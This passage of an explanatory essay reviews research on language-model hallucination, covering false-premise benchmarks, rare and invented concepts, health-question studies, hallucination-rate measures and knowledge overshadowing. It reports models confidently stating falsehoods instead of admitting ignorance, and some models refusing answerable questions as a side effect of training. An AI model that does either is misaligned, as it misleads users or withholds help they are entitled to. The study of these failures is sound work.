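A false premise can do more harm in a medical question, and researchers have measured how often models accept one in that setting. Omar and colleagues (2025, *Communications Medicine*) prepared 300 short descriptions of imaginary patients, which doctors checked. Each included one made-up laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. The researchers gave the cases to six models, including GPT-4o, and counted a reply as a hallucination if it elaborated on the made-up detail.

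With ordinary settings, the models did this in an average of 66% of their replies. A warning in the prompt reduced the average to 44%. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, and the warning reduced it by more than the average, from 53% to 23%.

The researchers also ran the models with random sampling turned off, so that each one always chose the most likely token. This made no significant difference. Most of the elaborations therefore came from the model's most probable reply going along with the invented detail, rather than from an unlucky random pick. A warning, by contrast, changes the probabilities themselves, as "yo be real" did for GPT-3.

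Every case in the study contained a fabrication, so the study did not test how the warning affects responses to accurate cases. A model that flags invented tests more readily may also flag real but rare ones, just as GPT-3 came to flag questions about pianos. The models tested were also older than those now best at rejecting nonsense.

The design resembles what can happen by accident when a model has to summarise a report containing a garbled name such as "basilar ganglia".

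### What counts as a good answer to a bad question

Recent benchmarks disagree about what a model should do with a faulty question. *RefusalBench* (2025) gives the model a passage and a question that conflicts with it. In one passage, John has never attended meetings, and the question is why he stopped. Other questions are faulty in themselves, such as what a square circle weighs or what colour sadness is. In each case the model has to refuse and identify a false premise as the reason.

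*Soohak* (2026), a set of research-level mathematics problems, includes some that reviewers had rejected because of logical flaws or missing assumptions. On these, a model gets credit for stating that the problem has no well-defined answer as written. It gets no credit for answering anyway or for refusing without discussing the mathematics, so it cannot score well just by declining to answer.

Another safeguard is to mix in questions that do have answers. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of ways to match a model's training examples to what it already knows, did this with a benchmark called UnknownBench. One of its three parts, FalseQA, contains 4,730 questions, some of which assume a relationship that does not exist. The other two parts use nonexistent concepts. The researchers selected equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions and measured *recall*, the share of unanswerable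 questions that the model refused, and *precision*, the share of its refusals that were justified. A model that refused everything would have a recall of 100% but a precision of only 50%.

A training method called Recall Rewrite produced by far the highest recall. The resulting model also refused ordinary factual questions most often, so some of the improvement may come from refusing more questions of every kind. The 2020 follow-up found the same trade-off when the prompt was changed instead of the training.

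### How recent models do

The widest comparison of recent models is BullshitBench. Peter Gostev of Arena, an organisation that ranks AI models, created the benchmark and updated it in March 2026. Its second version contains 100 questions that use real technical terms in ways that make no sense. According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmarks, 40 are about software and 15 each are about finance, law, medicine and physics. Some questions refer to a plausible framework that doesn't exist, and others apply a real mechanism where it cannot work.

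Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each reply as a clear rejection, a partial challenge or an acceptance of the nonsense. Gostev tested more than 80 models, many of them at several settings. The table gives Arena's figures for clear rejection.

| Model | Developer | Clear rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | 78% |
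| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | xAI | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 13% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 2% |

Until late 2025, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time, according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*. Claude Opus 4.1 clearly rejected 43% of the questions, and its successors reached more than 70% and then 91%. Larger models tend to do better, but size explains only part of the difference. DeepSeek V3.2 is bigger than Qwen 3.5 and did far worse. Arena concludes that developers can train models to reject nonsense and that scale alone does not produce this ability. The large improvement between Claude models supports this, although the test did not examine Anthropic's training methods.

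Many models can reason at length in writing before they reply, but Arena found that this often lowered the score. Arena suggests this is because developers train reasoning models to solve whatever problem they receive, so the models put the extra effort into building an answer.

Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique based on 8,000 of the published replies, offers a different explanation. The grading rules penalise a reply whose answer outweighs its objection. Reasoning made Claude's replies slightly shorter but made replies from other developers' models longer, and the extra length could obscure an objection. In 25 comparisons of the same model with more and less reasoning, more reasoning helped in eight, hurt in 11 and made no clear difference in six.

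The critique's broader complaint is that the benchmark combines noticing nonsense and refusing to go along with it in one score. Asked about the "Fiduciary Intensity" of a board resolution, Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this was not a standard legal term, then proposed a way to measure it. All three judges failed the reply. Ashita Orbis searched the failed replies for explicit signs of detection, such as "not a real concept", and found them in about 6%. Rescoring those replies as partial challenges would raise OpenAI's average only from 0.769 to 0.782 and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364, on a scale from 0 to 2.

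A search for set phrases will miss some detections, so the 6% figure is uncertain. Even so, calling a term unusual in the first sentence does little to help a user who then gets a scoring system for an imaginary legal concept. Even the critique grants that grading what the user sees is reasonable.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads the ranking and is also one of the three judges, which raises another doubt about the results. The critique found little sign that it favoured Claude models. The OpenAI judge was the most generous of the three, especially to OpenAI's models. Agreement between the judges fell just short of the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. That matters for small gaps in the ranking, but hardly for the gap between 91% and 13%.

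A more serious limitation is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would score 100%. Someone noticed GPT-3's false alarms in 2020 only by also asking it sensible questions about hard drives and pianos. Until someone also tests the current leaders, and the models released since the spring of 2026, on sensible questions, it will be unclear how much of their success comes from recognising nonsense and how much from objecting more often.

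## Do models err more on rare subjects or on familiar ones?

Language models have a higher error rate on questions about rare subjects than on questions about familiar ones, but they still get some familiar subjects wrong. They fail some easy tasks, and in a study published in April 2026 about half of five chatbots' answers to health questions were poor, partly because the researchers worded the questions to invite bad answers. Collections of funny mistakes give the impression that models err more on familiar subjects, because far more people can spot an error about a foot than one about an obscure ligament.

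### Facts that few documents mention

A model learns a fact from documents that state it, so facts stated in few documents should be harder to learn. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, where the "long tail" is the many things that each come up rarely. Using sets of factual questions, they counted the training documents that mention the people, places or things in both a question and its answer. For a question about Marie Curie's birthplace, they would count the documents that name both Curie and Warsaw.

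Accuracy rose with the count on several question sets and for models with up to 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The paper reports causal evidence for the link as well as a correlation. Larger models remembered rare facts better, but the researchers estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with little support in the training text. Supplying relevant documents with the question reduced the problem.

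The count measures *co-occurrence*, or how often two things appear in the same document. It applies to a fact rather than a whole subject, and a familiar subject has plenty of rare facts. Many documents mention the hand, but few also name the nerve that supplies one small muscle in it. The invented method of locating the frontal sinus, from the ear, nose and throat examination, was also a specialist detail about a real part of the body.

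In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, which is closer to the everyday meaning of "familiar". They tested models with questions made from facts in Wikidata, a public database. Models did poorly on the less popular facts, and retrieved text helped most with those. The researchers then built a system that used popularity to determine when to retrieve text, which improved results by up to 10% and cost less to run.

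*Head-to-Tail* (2023) sorted people, places and other entities into well-known, middling and obscure groups. GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2-70B were less accurate the more obscure the group. But GPT-4 answered only 48% of general questions about the well-known entities correctly, and did little better on the most popular of them. For questions about academics, its accuracy was 16% even in the well-known group, probably because a famous academic is still obscure compared with a film star.

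A model can be less accurate on rare subjects without making more false statements, because it may abstain when it doesn't know the answer. *Head-to-Tail* found that models left a notable share of questions unanswered even about the most popular entities. Researchers therefore have to count false answers and abstentions separately to find out whether models invent more about rare subjects.

### Concepts that nobody has written about

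Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested the extreme case of rarity by asking models about 62,411 concepts that apparently do not exist. Their program made the concepts by recombining real ones. For a technical term, it replaced half the words with words from other terms or with blends of two words, so "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". For an event, it attached a distinctive word to a common pattern, as in "Battle for Wagner". It then searched more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text and discarded every concept that appeared.

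Nearly half of the concepts are medical. One is "urodynamic carotid stenosis". Carotid stenosis is a real condition, the narrowing of an artery in the neck, but "urodynamic" refers to the flow of urine. Like "basilar ganglia", the phrase joins real words that do not belong together.

Since the concepts do not exist, any reply that describes one as real counts as a hallucination, and nobody has to check its details. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each reply as an abstention or not. On a sample of 120 replies, its classifications matched those of four human readers about as well as the readers matched one another.

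Six widely used open models, all fairly small, answered questions about the full list. Their hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. On average, the six models treated a concept as real in 16.2% of replies when asked directly whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. The highest average among the six for any type of question was 86.7%, for Gemma 3 12B on questions about meaning.

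The table shows the same contrast for a subset of 1,060 invented medical, scientific and legal terms, with some other models added.

| Model | Treated the term as real when asked whether it exists | Treated the term as real when asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% |
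| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |

Asking what a term means implies that the term exists, as did the searches for made-up sayings about badgers. Gemini 2.5 Pro could usually tell that a term was not real when asked directly, but it explained about a third of the same terms when the question implied they were real. It accepted 29% of the invented events and works under either wording.

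Specialist training gave mixed results. On invented biomedical terms, Google's MedGemma 4B hallucinated in 47% of replies, while the general model it was built from did so in 90%. BioMistral, another medical model, hallucinated in 76%, compared with 67% for its general counterpart. Larger models weren't always better either. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters explained 51% of the invented terms, nearly twice the share for the 8-billion-parameter version.

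Models sometimes made false claims even when they abstained. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which a model had abstained and found that 23 included specific claims about related things. Eleven of those 23 replies contained something false or nonexistent. A reader who sees "I'm not aware of this condition" may well place too much trust in the next sentence.

To compare invented concepts with rare real ones, the researchers also asked about real concepts that appear at most 15 times in the text collection and others that appear at least 500 times. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, type of question and type of concept. The rates for invented concepts correlated strongly with those for rare concepts (0.755, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and only weakly with those for common ones (0.322). Most models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts,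 for example by admitting uncertainty or suggesting a misspelling.

This is good evidence that models treat invented and rare concepts alike when deciding whether to answer. It is weaker evidence about errors, because a model can answer correctly about a rare disease but not about an invented one. The gap between the two correlations could also be partly statistical. If most models rarely abstain on common concepts, their abstention rates there vary little, which weakens any correlation.

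The researchers also tested models on well-known concepts, a check that BullshitBench lacks. Several of the models that abstained most on invented concepts also abstained more on well-known ones, so some of their success came from general caution.

Jung and Gonen acknowledge that something can exist even if it is absent from a text collection. Their list includes "levamisole dermatitis", a phrase a doctor could use for a real skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. They also noticed that chatbots with web search often abstained correctly, probably because a search for an invented term finds nothing. A search for a rare real term may return a few pages, and the model could still misdescribe the term. The newest commercial models in the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, date from 2025.

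### Errors on easy tasks

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested three families of models (OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open model BLOOM) on tasks that people find easy or hard. Several of the researchers work at Universitat Politècnica de València. According to the university's announcement, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, the models were less accurate on tasks that people consider difficult but were not fully reliable even on simple ones, so there was no "safe zone" in which a user could stop checking.

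Newer models had improved mainly on the hard tasks. They were also much more likely than older ones to give a wrong answer instead of avoiding the question, and they did not avoid harder questions more often than easier ones. A person who can solve a doctoral-level problem can normally be relied on to add two numbers, but the study found that the same can't be assumed of language models.

It did not find that models do worse on easy tasks than on hard ones. An easy task can also involve unfamiliar material. Addition is easy, for example, but the sum of two particular long numbers may never have appeared in any document.

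Nobody seems to have published a direct rerun of these tests on the models of 2026. The closest follow-up is *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind. It used tasks such as counting and travel planning, which the researchers could lengthen without making any single step harder. Leading models often failed, but the tasks required long chains of simple steps, so the failures are weak evidence about factual knowledge.

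The other half of the DeepMind study, which bears more directly on familiarity, altered well-known logic and mathematics puzzles until the solution was trivial. A puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, for example, would become trivial if the boat held all three. Models failed on such versions even when they could solve differently described problems that needed the same logic, so the resemblance to a famous puzzle probably caused the errors. This is evidence that familiarity can do harm when a question only looks like a well-known one, but it does not suggest that models know less about hands than about barreleyes.

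### Fifty health questions

In February 2025, researchers put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Two experts in each field rated the answers, and the results appeared in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a report from the infectious-disease research centre CIDRAP, 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly so. The chatbots refused to answer only twice.

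The study's 50% is the share of answers rated "problematic", a wider category than "false", so it is not a hallucination rate. The publisher's announcement, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay reader towards ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional advice. The experts also scored completeness and looked for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims, so an answer could be rated problematic without containing an invented fact.

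The researchers designed the questions to "strain" the chatbots towards misinformation, and this is plain in some of the wording quoted in LBC's *AI chatbots often ‘hallucinate’ and give inaccurate medical information, study says*. "Which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy to treat cancer?" implies that some are, much as Lacker's question implied that a foot has eyes. "Do vaccines cause cancer?" raises a false idea but can be answered with a simple no.

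Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers but only 51 of the 126 unproblematic ones. Closed questions produced the rest. The form of the question therefore had a large effect, but the totals do not separate the effect of a misleading premise from the other risks of an open-ended question. For example, open-ended questions usually asked for a list, and longer answers leave more room for error. The researchers accept that their approach may have overstated the problem, but they did not ask neutral versions of the same questions, so the size of any overstatement is unknown.

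Chatbots' answers to patients' questions suggest that hostile wording is not the whole explanation. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that when Draelos and colleagues tested four chatbots on requests for medical advice, the share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. The two studies may have used different thresholds for a problematic answer, so the difference between their results does not measure the effect of hostile wording.

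The *BMJ Open* study also cannot show that models err more on familiar subjects than on rare ones, because it tested no rare subjects. Its results do not follow familiarity in any obvious way. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, with 22% and 26% of answers problematic, according to epocrates' *Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026), a summary for clinicians. They did worst on nutrition and athletic performance, which are at least as familiar. The researchers considered all five topics prone to misinformation, so some of the errors probably came from human writing.

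BMJ Group says that 29 of Grok's 50 answers in the study, or 58%, were highly problematic. But LBC gives 58% as the share that were problematic to any degree, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. LBC's version is more likely to be right, because 29 highly problematic answers from Grok would leave only 20 for the other four chatbots combined, and the study found no significant overall difference in quality between the five.

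Newer models have done better on medical questions that were not designed to mislead them. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* collected 150 answers to patients' questions about breathing problems from each of three models. Major factual errors appeared in 2.7% of the answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 5.3% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 7.3% from Grok 4.1. Graders found 88%, 81% and 74% of the answers clinically acceptable, respectively, so most of the unacceptable answers had faults other than major factual errors.

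A smaller test covered a rarer subject, the triangular fibrocartilage complex, which is a set of cartilage and ligaments on the little-finger side of the wrist. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* found an inaccurate or misleading statement in eight of 44 answers (18%). Microsoft's Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave four of these answers each, while ChatGPT 5.5 and the search-based chatbot Perplexity gave none. The rates for breathing problems were lower, but this doesn't show that the rarer subject is harder, because "misleading statement" is a looser criterion than "major factual error" and each chatbot gave only 11 answers about the wrist.

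### What current error rates measure

Published hallucination rates for the leading models vary widely, partly because they have different denominators. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines the other 10. Its 30 wrong answers are 30% of all the questions, 33% of the 90 it attempted, and 75% of the 40 it did not answer correctly.

The 75% figure corresponds to the "hallucination rate" in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The measure is useful because it can differ between models that are equally accurate. Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. When GPT-5 did not have the right answer, it was less likely than Grok 4 to say so.

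The current edition is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers, calculated from the published figures, for two leading models of late 2026 and three earlier ones. The figures for GPT-5.5 come from a spring 2026 edition. All the table's percentages are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

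| Model | Edition | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 36% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |

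Claude Fable 5.1 has a slightly higher hallucination rate than Grok 4 had, but it gave a false answer to 22% of the questions, compared with Grok 4's 39%. The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and those become fewer as the model learns more. The "wrong" column shows how often a model's answers are false, while the hallucination rate shows whether it admits ignorance.

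A model that knows little can also have a very low hallucination rate. In a September 2026 edition from Artificial Analysis, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. It must have declined or partly answered about 99% of the questions it did not get right. Among the October models, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but it was not in the top three for net score, so it answered at most about half of the questions correctly.

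Gemini 4 Carbon had broad knowledge but answered fewer questions than Claude Fable 5.1. For every 100 questions, it gave about nine fewer correct answers and about 17 fewer false ones. A doctor checking a dose would probably accept that trade-off, while a person brainstorming for a quiz might not.

None of these figures is the error rate for ordinary questions. The benchmark asks difficult questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and its makers removed questions that had become too easy before the October edition. A question about the number of bones in the hand would soon be removed too. The results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how models behave near the limits of their knowledge, but almost no evidence about how often they are wrong about familiar subjects such as eyes and feet.

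HalluHard, a February 2026 benchmark from researchers in Switzerland and Germany, also focuses on specialist questions. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On research questions, search reduced references to nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7%. Claims that the cited source did not support fell by a smaller proportion, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Longer answers made more claims and so had more chances to be wrong, which is another reason not to compare these rates with those for short factual questions.

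### Why anecdotes make familiar errors look common

A wrong answer becomes publicly known only if someone notices it and shares it. A chatbot's claim that a foot has two eyes is easy to notice and funny enough to share. When a chatbot names the wrong nerve for a small muscle, most readers have no reason to doubt it, and the few who do are unlikely to find the mistake funny enough to share.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million questions about familiar parts of the body and 100,000 about obscure ones. It gets 1% of the familiar questions and 30% of the obscure ones wrong, so it makes 10,000 errors about familiar parts and 30,000 about obscure ones. If readers notice one in ten of the familiar errors but only one in 1,000 of the obscure ones, they catch 1,000 and 30 respectively. About 97% of the errors they catch would be about familiar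 parts, even though the chatbot was 30 times as likely to answer an obscure question falsely.

Sharing widens the gap. If readers post one in ten of the familiar errors they catch and one in 100 of the obscure ones, about 100 familiar errors will reach the public and probably no obscure ones. The example has three obscure errors for every familiar one, so familiar errors will outnumber obscure ones among those shared whenever readers are more than three times as likely to notice and share a familiar error as an obscure one.

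The number of questions also matters. If people asked only 10,000 obscure questions, the same error rates would produce 3,000 obscure errors and 10,000 familiar ones. Most false answers would then concern familiar subjects because people ask about them more, even though models would still be more likely to err on an obscure question.

The well-known cases are also biased because people such as Lacker, and the users who typed invented sayings into Google, went looking for them. Researchers can collect failures in the same way. After their *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues published dozens of examples of newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failing in the ways the paper had described. They rightly labelled the examples anecdotal. Such a list can prove that a kind of error still occurs, but it can't show how often because it doesn't count all the prompts tried.

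The "basilar ganglia" case is a partial exception, because the error was a small change to a technical name that most readers would have missed. Such errors probably go unnoticed far more often than errors like eyes on feet, even when everybody knows the organ.

Benchmarks have the opposite bias, since their makers drop the questions that models answer easily. So neither screenshots nor benchmark scores can settle whether models are worse at familiar anatomy. A fair test would ask the same kind of question about structures that people write about often and structures they rarely mention, such as which nerve supplies the biceps and which supplies a muscle that only surgeons discuss. The researchers would choose the questions before seeing any answers and count every right answer, false answer and abstention. Nobody seems to have published such a test for current models.

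## When models are wrong, do they fall back on better-known answers?

Models sometimes fall back on better-known answers when they are wrong. When ChatGPT named the wrong birthplace for a basketball player, it usually chose a more famous city than the right one, but its wrong answers about film directors were usually more obscure than the right ones. The tendency to give familiar answers is clearer in tests with altered pictures, where models often report four legs on a dog that has five.

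As with the barreleye's "femur", a model can be wrong about an obscure subject and still give a well-known answer.

### Directors, singers and birthplaces

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) compared six models' wrong answers with the correct ones. The questions, drawn from Wikidata, asked who directed a film (10,964 questions), who performed a song (2,157) or which city a basketball player was born in (13,309). The models were the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, a small Llama 3 model and four Qwen models. Each model always chose its most likely token, so random sampling did not cause its wrong answers.

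The researchers measured an answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page about it. They measured co-occurrence by counting the Wikipedia pages that mention both the answer and the subject of the question. Both counts stand in for the models' training text, which the researchers could not search.

Depending on the type of question, about 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the right answer, and 20% to 40% appeared alongside the subject of the question more often than the right answer did. Ni and colleagues suggest that a model may name a famous director instead of an obscure one, or a film's producer instead of its director.

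The median popularity of ChatGPT's answers shows how much the three types of question differ.

| Question | Answered correctly | Right answers it gave | Right answers it missed | Wrong answers it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of a film | 94% | 28 | 21 | 5 |
| Performer of a song | 72% | 64 | 31.5 | 39 |
| Birthplace of a player | 35% | 132 | 75 | 186 |

The wrong birthplaces ChatGPT gave typically had pages in 186 language editions, compared with 75 for the true ones. For films, the wrong directors typically had pages in only five, compared with 21 for the true ones. ChatGPT's wrong answers about films were therefore typically less well known than the true ones, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests.

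The film result may be partly an artefact. In a later part of the study, the researchers set popularity to zero when they could not find a name in Wikidata. If they did the same here, invented and misspelled directors would have lowered the median. But invented directors are not famous, so those errors would still count against the idea that the model falls back on well-known names.

The other five models had similar results for popularity. On films and songs, 44% to 64% of their wrong answers were more popular than the right one, and on birthplaces 69% to 79% were. Their results for co-occurrence were much weaker than ChatGPT's. Only 5% to 16% of their wrong answers on films and songs co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did. The share was 33% to 47% for birthplaces, but few pages mention both a player and a city. In ChatGPT's errors, the median was one page for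 the right city and one for the wrong city, so a single extra page could reverse the comparison.

### What chance alone would give

Ni and colleagues do not say how often a wrong answer would be more popular than the right one by chance. If a model didn't know a film's director and picked a name at random from the answers to the other questions, the wrong answer would be more popular about half the time, because either director could be the more famous. Most of the shares for films and songs are close to half.

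Random guessing could make more than half of the wrong answers better known than the correct ones, because models tend to miss questions with obscure answers. The performers ChatGPT failed to name had a median popularity of 31.5, compared with 64 for those it named correctly. A name drawn at random from the whole list would usually be better known than a performer from the obscure end. If the model instead drew from every director who ever worked, most of them obscure, fewer than half of its wrong answers would be better known.

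The medians allow a rough check. If ChatGPT had picked its wrong answers at random from all the right answers, their median popularity should fall between the medians for the right answers it gave and those it missed. For songs this range is 31.5 to 64, and the actual figure was 39, so there is no sign that ChatGPT favoured famous performers when it was wrong. For birthplaces the range is 75 to 132, and the actual figure was 186. Birthplaces are therefore the only type of question on which ChatGPT's wrong answers were clearly more popular than random picks would be.

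ChatGPT also repeated wrong answers far more often for birthplaces than for directors and performers. Its 8,667 wrong birthplaces included only about 1,150 different cities, whereas for directors and performers it gave about four different names for every five wrong answers. This is partly because there are fewer cities than directors. But a large city is also a sensible guess when a player's birthplace is unknown, since many players come from large cities. No director is as safe a guess for a film, because even a prolific director made only a tiny share of all films.

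Models may therefore fall back on a popular answer mainly for the kinds of questions where popular answers are often right. If so, anatomy should resemble birthplaces more than films, because a few well-known nerves supply many muscles. A model that does not know which nerve supplies a particular muscle would then tend to name one of those few. This is a conjecture, and Ni and colleagues did not ask about anatomy.

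### Confidence in popular wrong answers

Ni and colleagues also measured how confident the models were in their wrong answers. They averaged the probabilities of an answer's tokens, which gives a higher figure than multiplying them to get the answer probability (0.75 instead of 0.54 in the earlier "basal ganglia" example). This choice explains some of the overconfidence in the study, but probably not all of it. One Qwen model got 4% of the birthplaces right with an average confidence of 0.79.

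The researchers measured how strongly each model's confidence correlated with each measure of popularity, holding the other measures constant. ChatGPT's confidence in its wrong answers correlated with co-occurrence at 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs (1 would be a perfect correlation). The other models' correlations were lower but still positive, from 0.14 to 0.46. The link disappeared for birthplaces, where ChatGPT's correlation was 0.04 and those of the two other models included were slightly negative. The popularity of the answer alone was less consistently linked to confidence. When models gave wrong answers about films, the other five were more confident in more popular answers, but ChatGPT was slightly less confident in them.

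The paper's two findings come largely from different types of question. On birthplaces, wrong answers were clearly more popular than chance would predict, but their popularity had little to do with the models' confidence. Confidence did rise with co-occurrence on films and songs, though the wrong answers there were not especially popular. Ni and colleagues point out that nearly all the wrong cities were well known and hardly any co-occurred often with the player, so there was little variation to relate to confidence. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the study with no type of question on which models clearly preferred famous answers and were also most confident in the most famous ones.

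The researchers then used popularity to correct the confidence scores. They trained a small neural network to take the model's confidence and the three popularity measures (for the subject, the answer and the two together) and estimate whether an answer was right. On questions held back from training, the correction lowered average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254 without changing the answers.

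A standard method that only rescales the confidence scores, without using popularity, achieved 90% of that improvement, bringing the average down to 0.305. Popularity was more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers could sort 77.1% of answers correctly with confidence alone and 83.7% with all three popularity measures. The measures helped because wrong answers usually co-occurred less with the subject than correct answers did, even when the wrong answer was famous. When the models estimated popularity themselves, without a Wikipedia search, the researchers could sort 79.0% correctly.

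The study is correlational, as its authors acknowledge, and the models it tested date from 2023 and 2024. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were no less confident in wrong answers that co-occurred with the subject, but the largest had only 32 billion parameters.

### How a common fact can displace a rare one

In *knowledge overshadowing*, a more common fact displaces a less common one that shares its wording or context. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models on controlled text to find out when this happens. Unlike Ni and colleagues' correlations, these experiments test cause and effect.

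The median nerve supplies most of the small muscles at the base of the thumb, but the ulnar nerve supplies one of them, the adductor pollicis. Suppose the training text contains ten sentences such as "The nerve to the opponens pollicis, a thumb muscle, is the median nerve," and one sentence of the same form that names the adductor pollicis and the ulnar nerve.

All 11 sentences share the words "The nerve to the", "a thumb muscle" and "is the". In ten of them the next word is "median", so the model learns to predict "median" from the shared words alone. To get the adductor right, it has to give enough weight to the muscle's name, the only part of the question that points to "ulnar". If the name has too little influence, the probabilities move towards those the shared words alone would produce, and the model writes "median". The training text contained only true sentences, but the false answer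 combines the beginning of one with the ending of the others.

Zhang and colleagues measure this with a *relative hallucination rate*. They divide the share of rare questions that get the common answer by the share of common questions that get it, where it is correct. If a model answers "median" to 40% of questions about the adductor and 80% of questions about the other muscles, the rate is 50%. Without the division, a model that has simply learned little could appear to show overshadowing.

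They found that the rate rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the ratio between common and rare sentences:

R(P) = α log(P / P₀)

Here P is the ratio, α determines how steep the line is, and P₀ is the ratio at which the line reaches zero. Because of the logarithm, every tenfold increase in the ratio adds the same amount, α log 10, whether the ratio goes from 1:1 to 10:1 or from 10:1 to 100:1.

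For instance, suppose the rate is 10% when common and rare sentences are equally frequent, and rises by 30 percentage points each time the ratio of common to rare sentences grows tenfold. The rate is then 40% at 10:1 and 70% at 100:1. Reaching 10:1 takes nine extra common sentences for each rare one, and reaching 100:1 takes another 90. The rate would hit 100% at 1,000:1, so the pattern can't continue beyond that ratio. The researchers tested ratios between 2:1 and 100:1.

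The same kind of line describes the effects of relative question length and model size. Relative length is the length of the whole question divided by the length of the part that makes it different. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words, and only "singer" separates it from questions about the country's politicians, so its relative length is 7. Zhang and colleagues report that a model answered this question with Kim Jong Un. Larger models replaced the rare answer more often.

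To fit these lines, the researchers trained models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on sentences of randomly chosen tokens. Because the sentences were meaningless, no outside knowledge could interfere, and the researchers could change one influence while holding the other two fixed. They then further trained ordinary pretrained models on invented facts in normal English. In one set, five events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul. The lines fitted to the meaningless sentences predicted the error rates in these tests with an average relative error of 8%. If the true rate was 50%, a typical prediction would be 46% or 54%.

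That is good evidence that an imbalance in the training text can cause false answers by itself, even if every sentence is true. It also means that models can make these errors on familiar subjects, because the errors depend on how often a fact appears compared with competing facts. Even if thousands of documents state a fact, a model could still replace it with one that millions state.

The result for size seems to conflict with Kandpal, Deng and colleagues' finding that larger models remember rare facts better, but Zhang and colleagues trained their models on little except lopsided pairs. A larger model may learn more rare facts from ordinary text and still follow the majority more closely when trained on such pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to larger models compressing information more efficiently. They show mathematically that a common pattern becomes easier to generalise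 as the ratio and the length grow, which fits the results but does not prove that the common pattern must override the rare fact.

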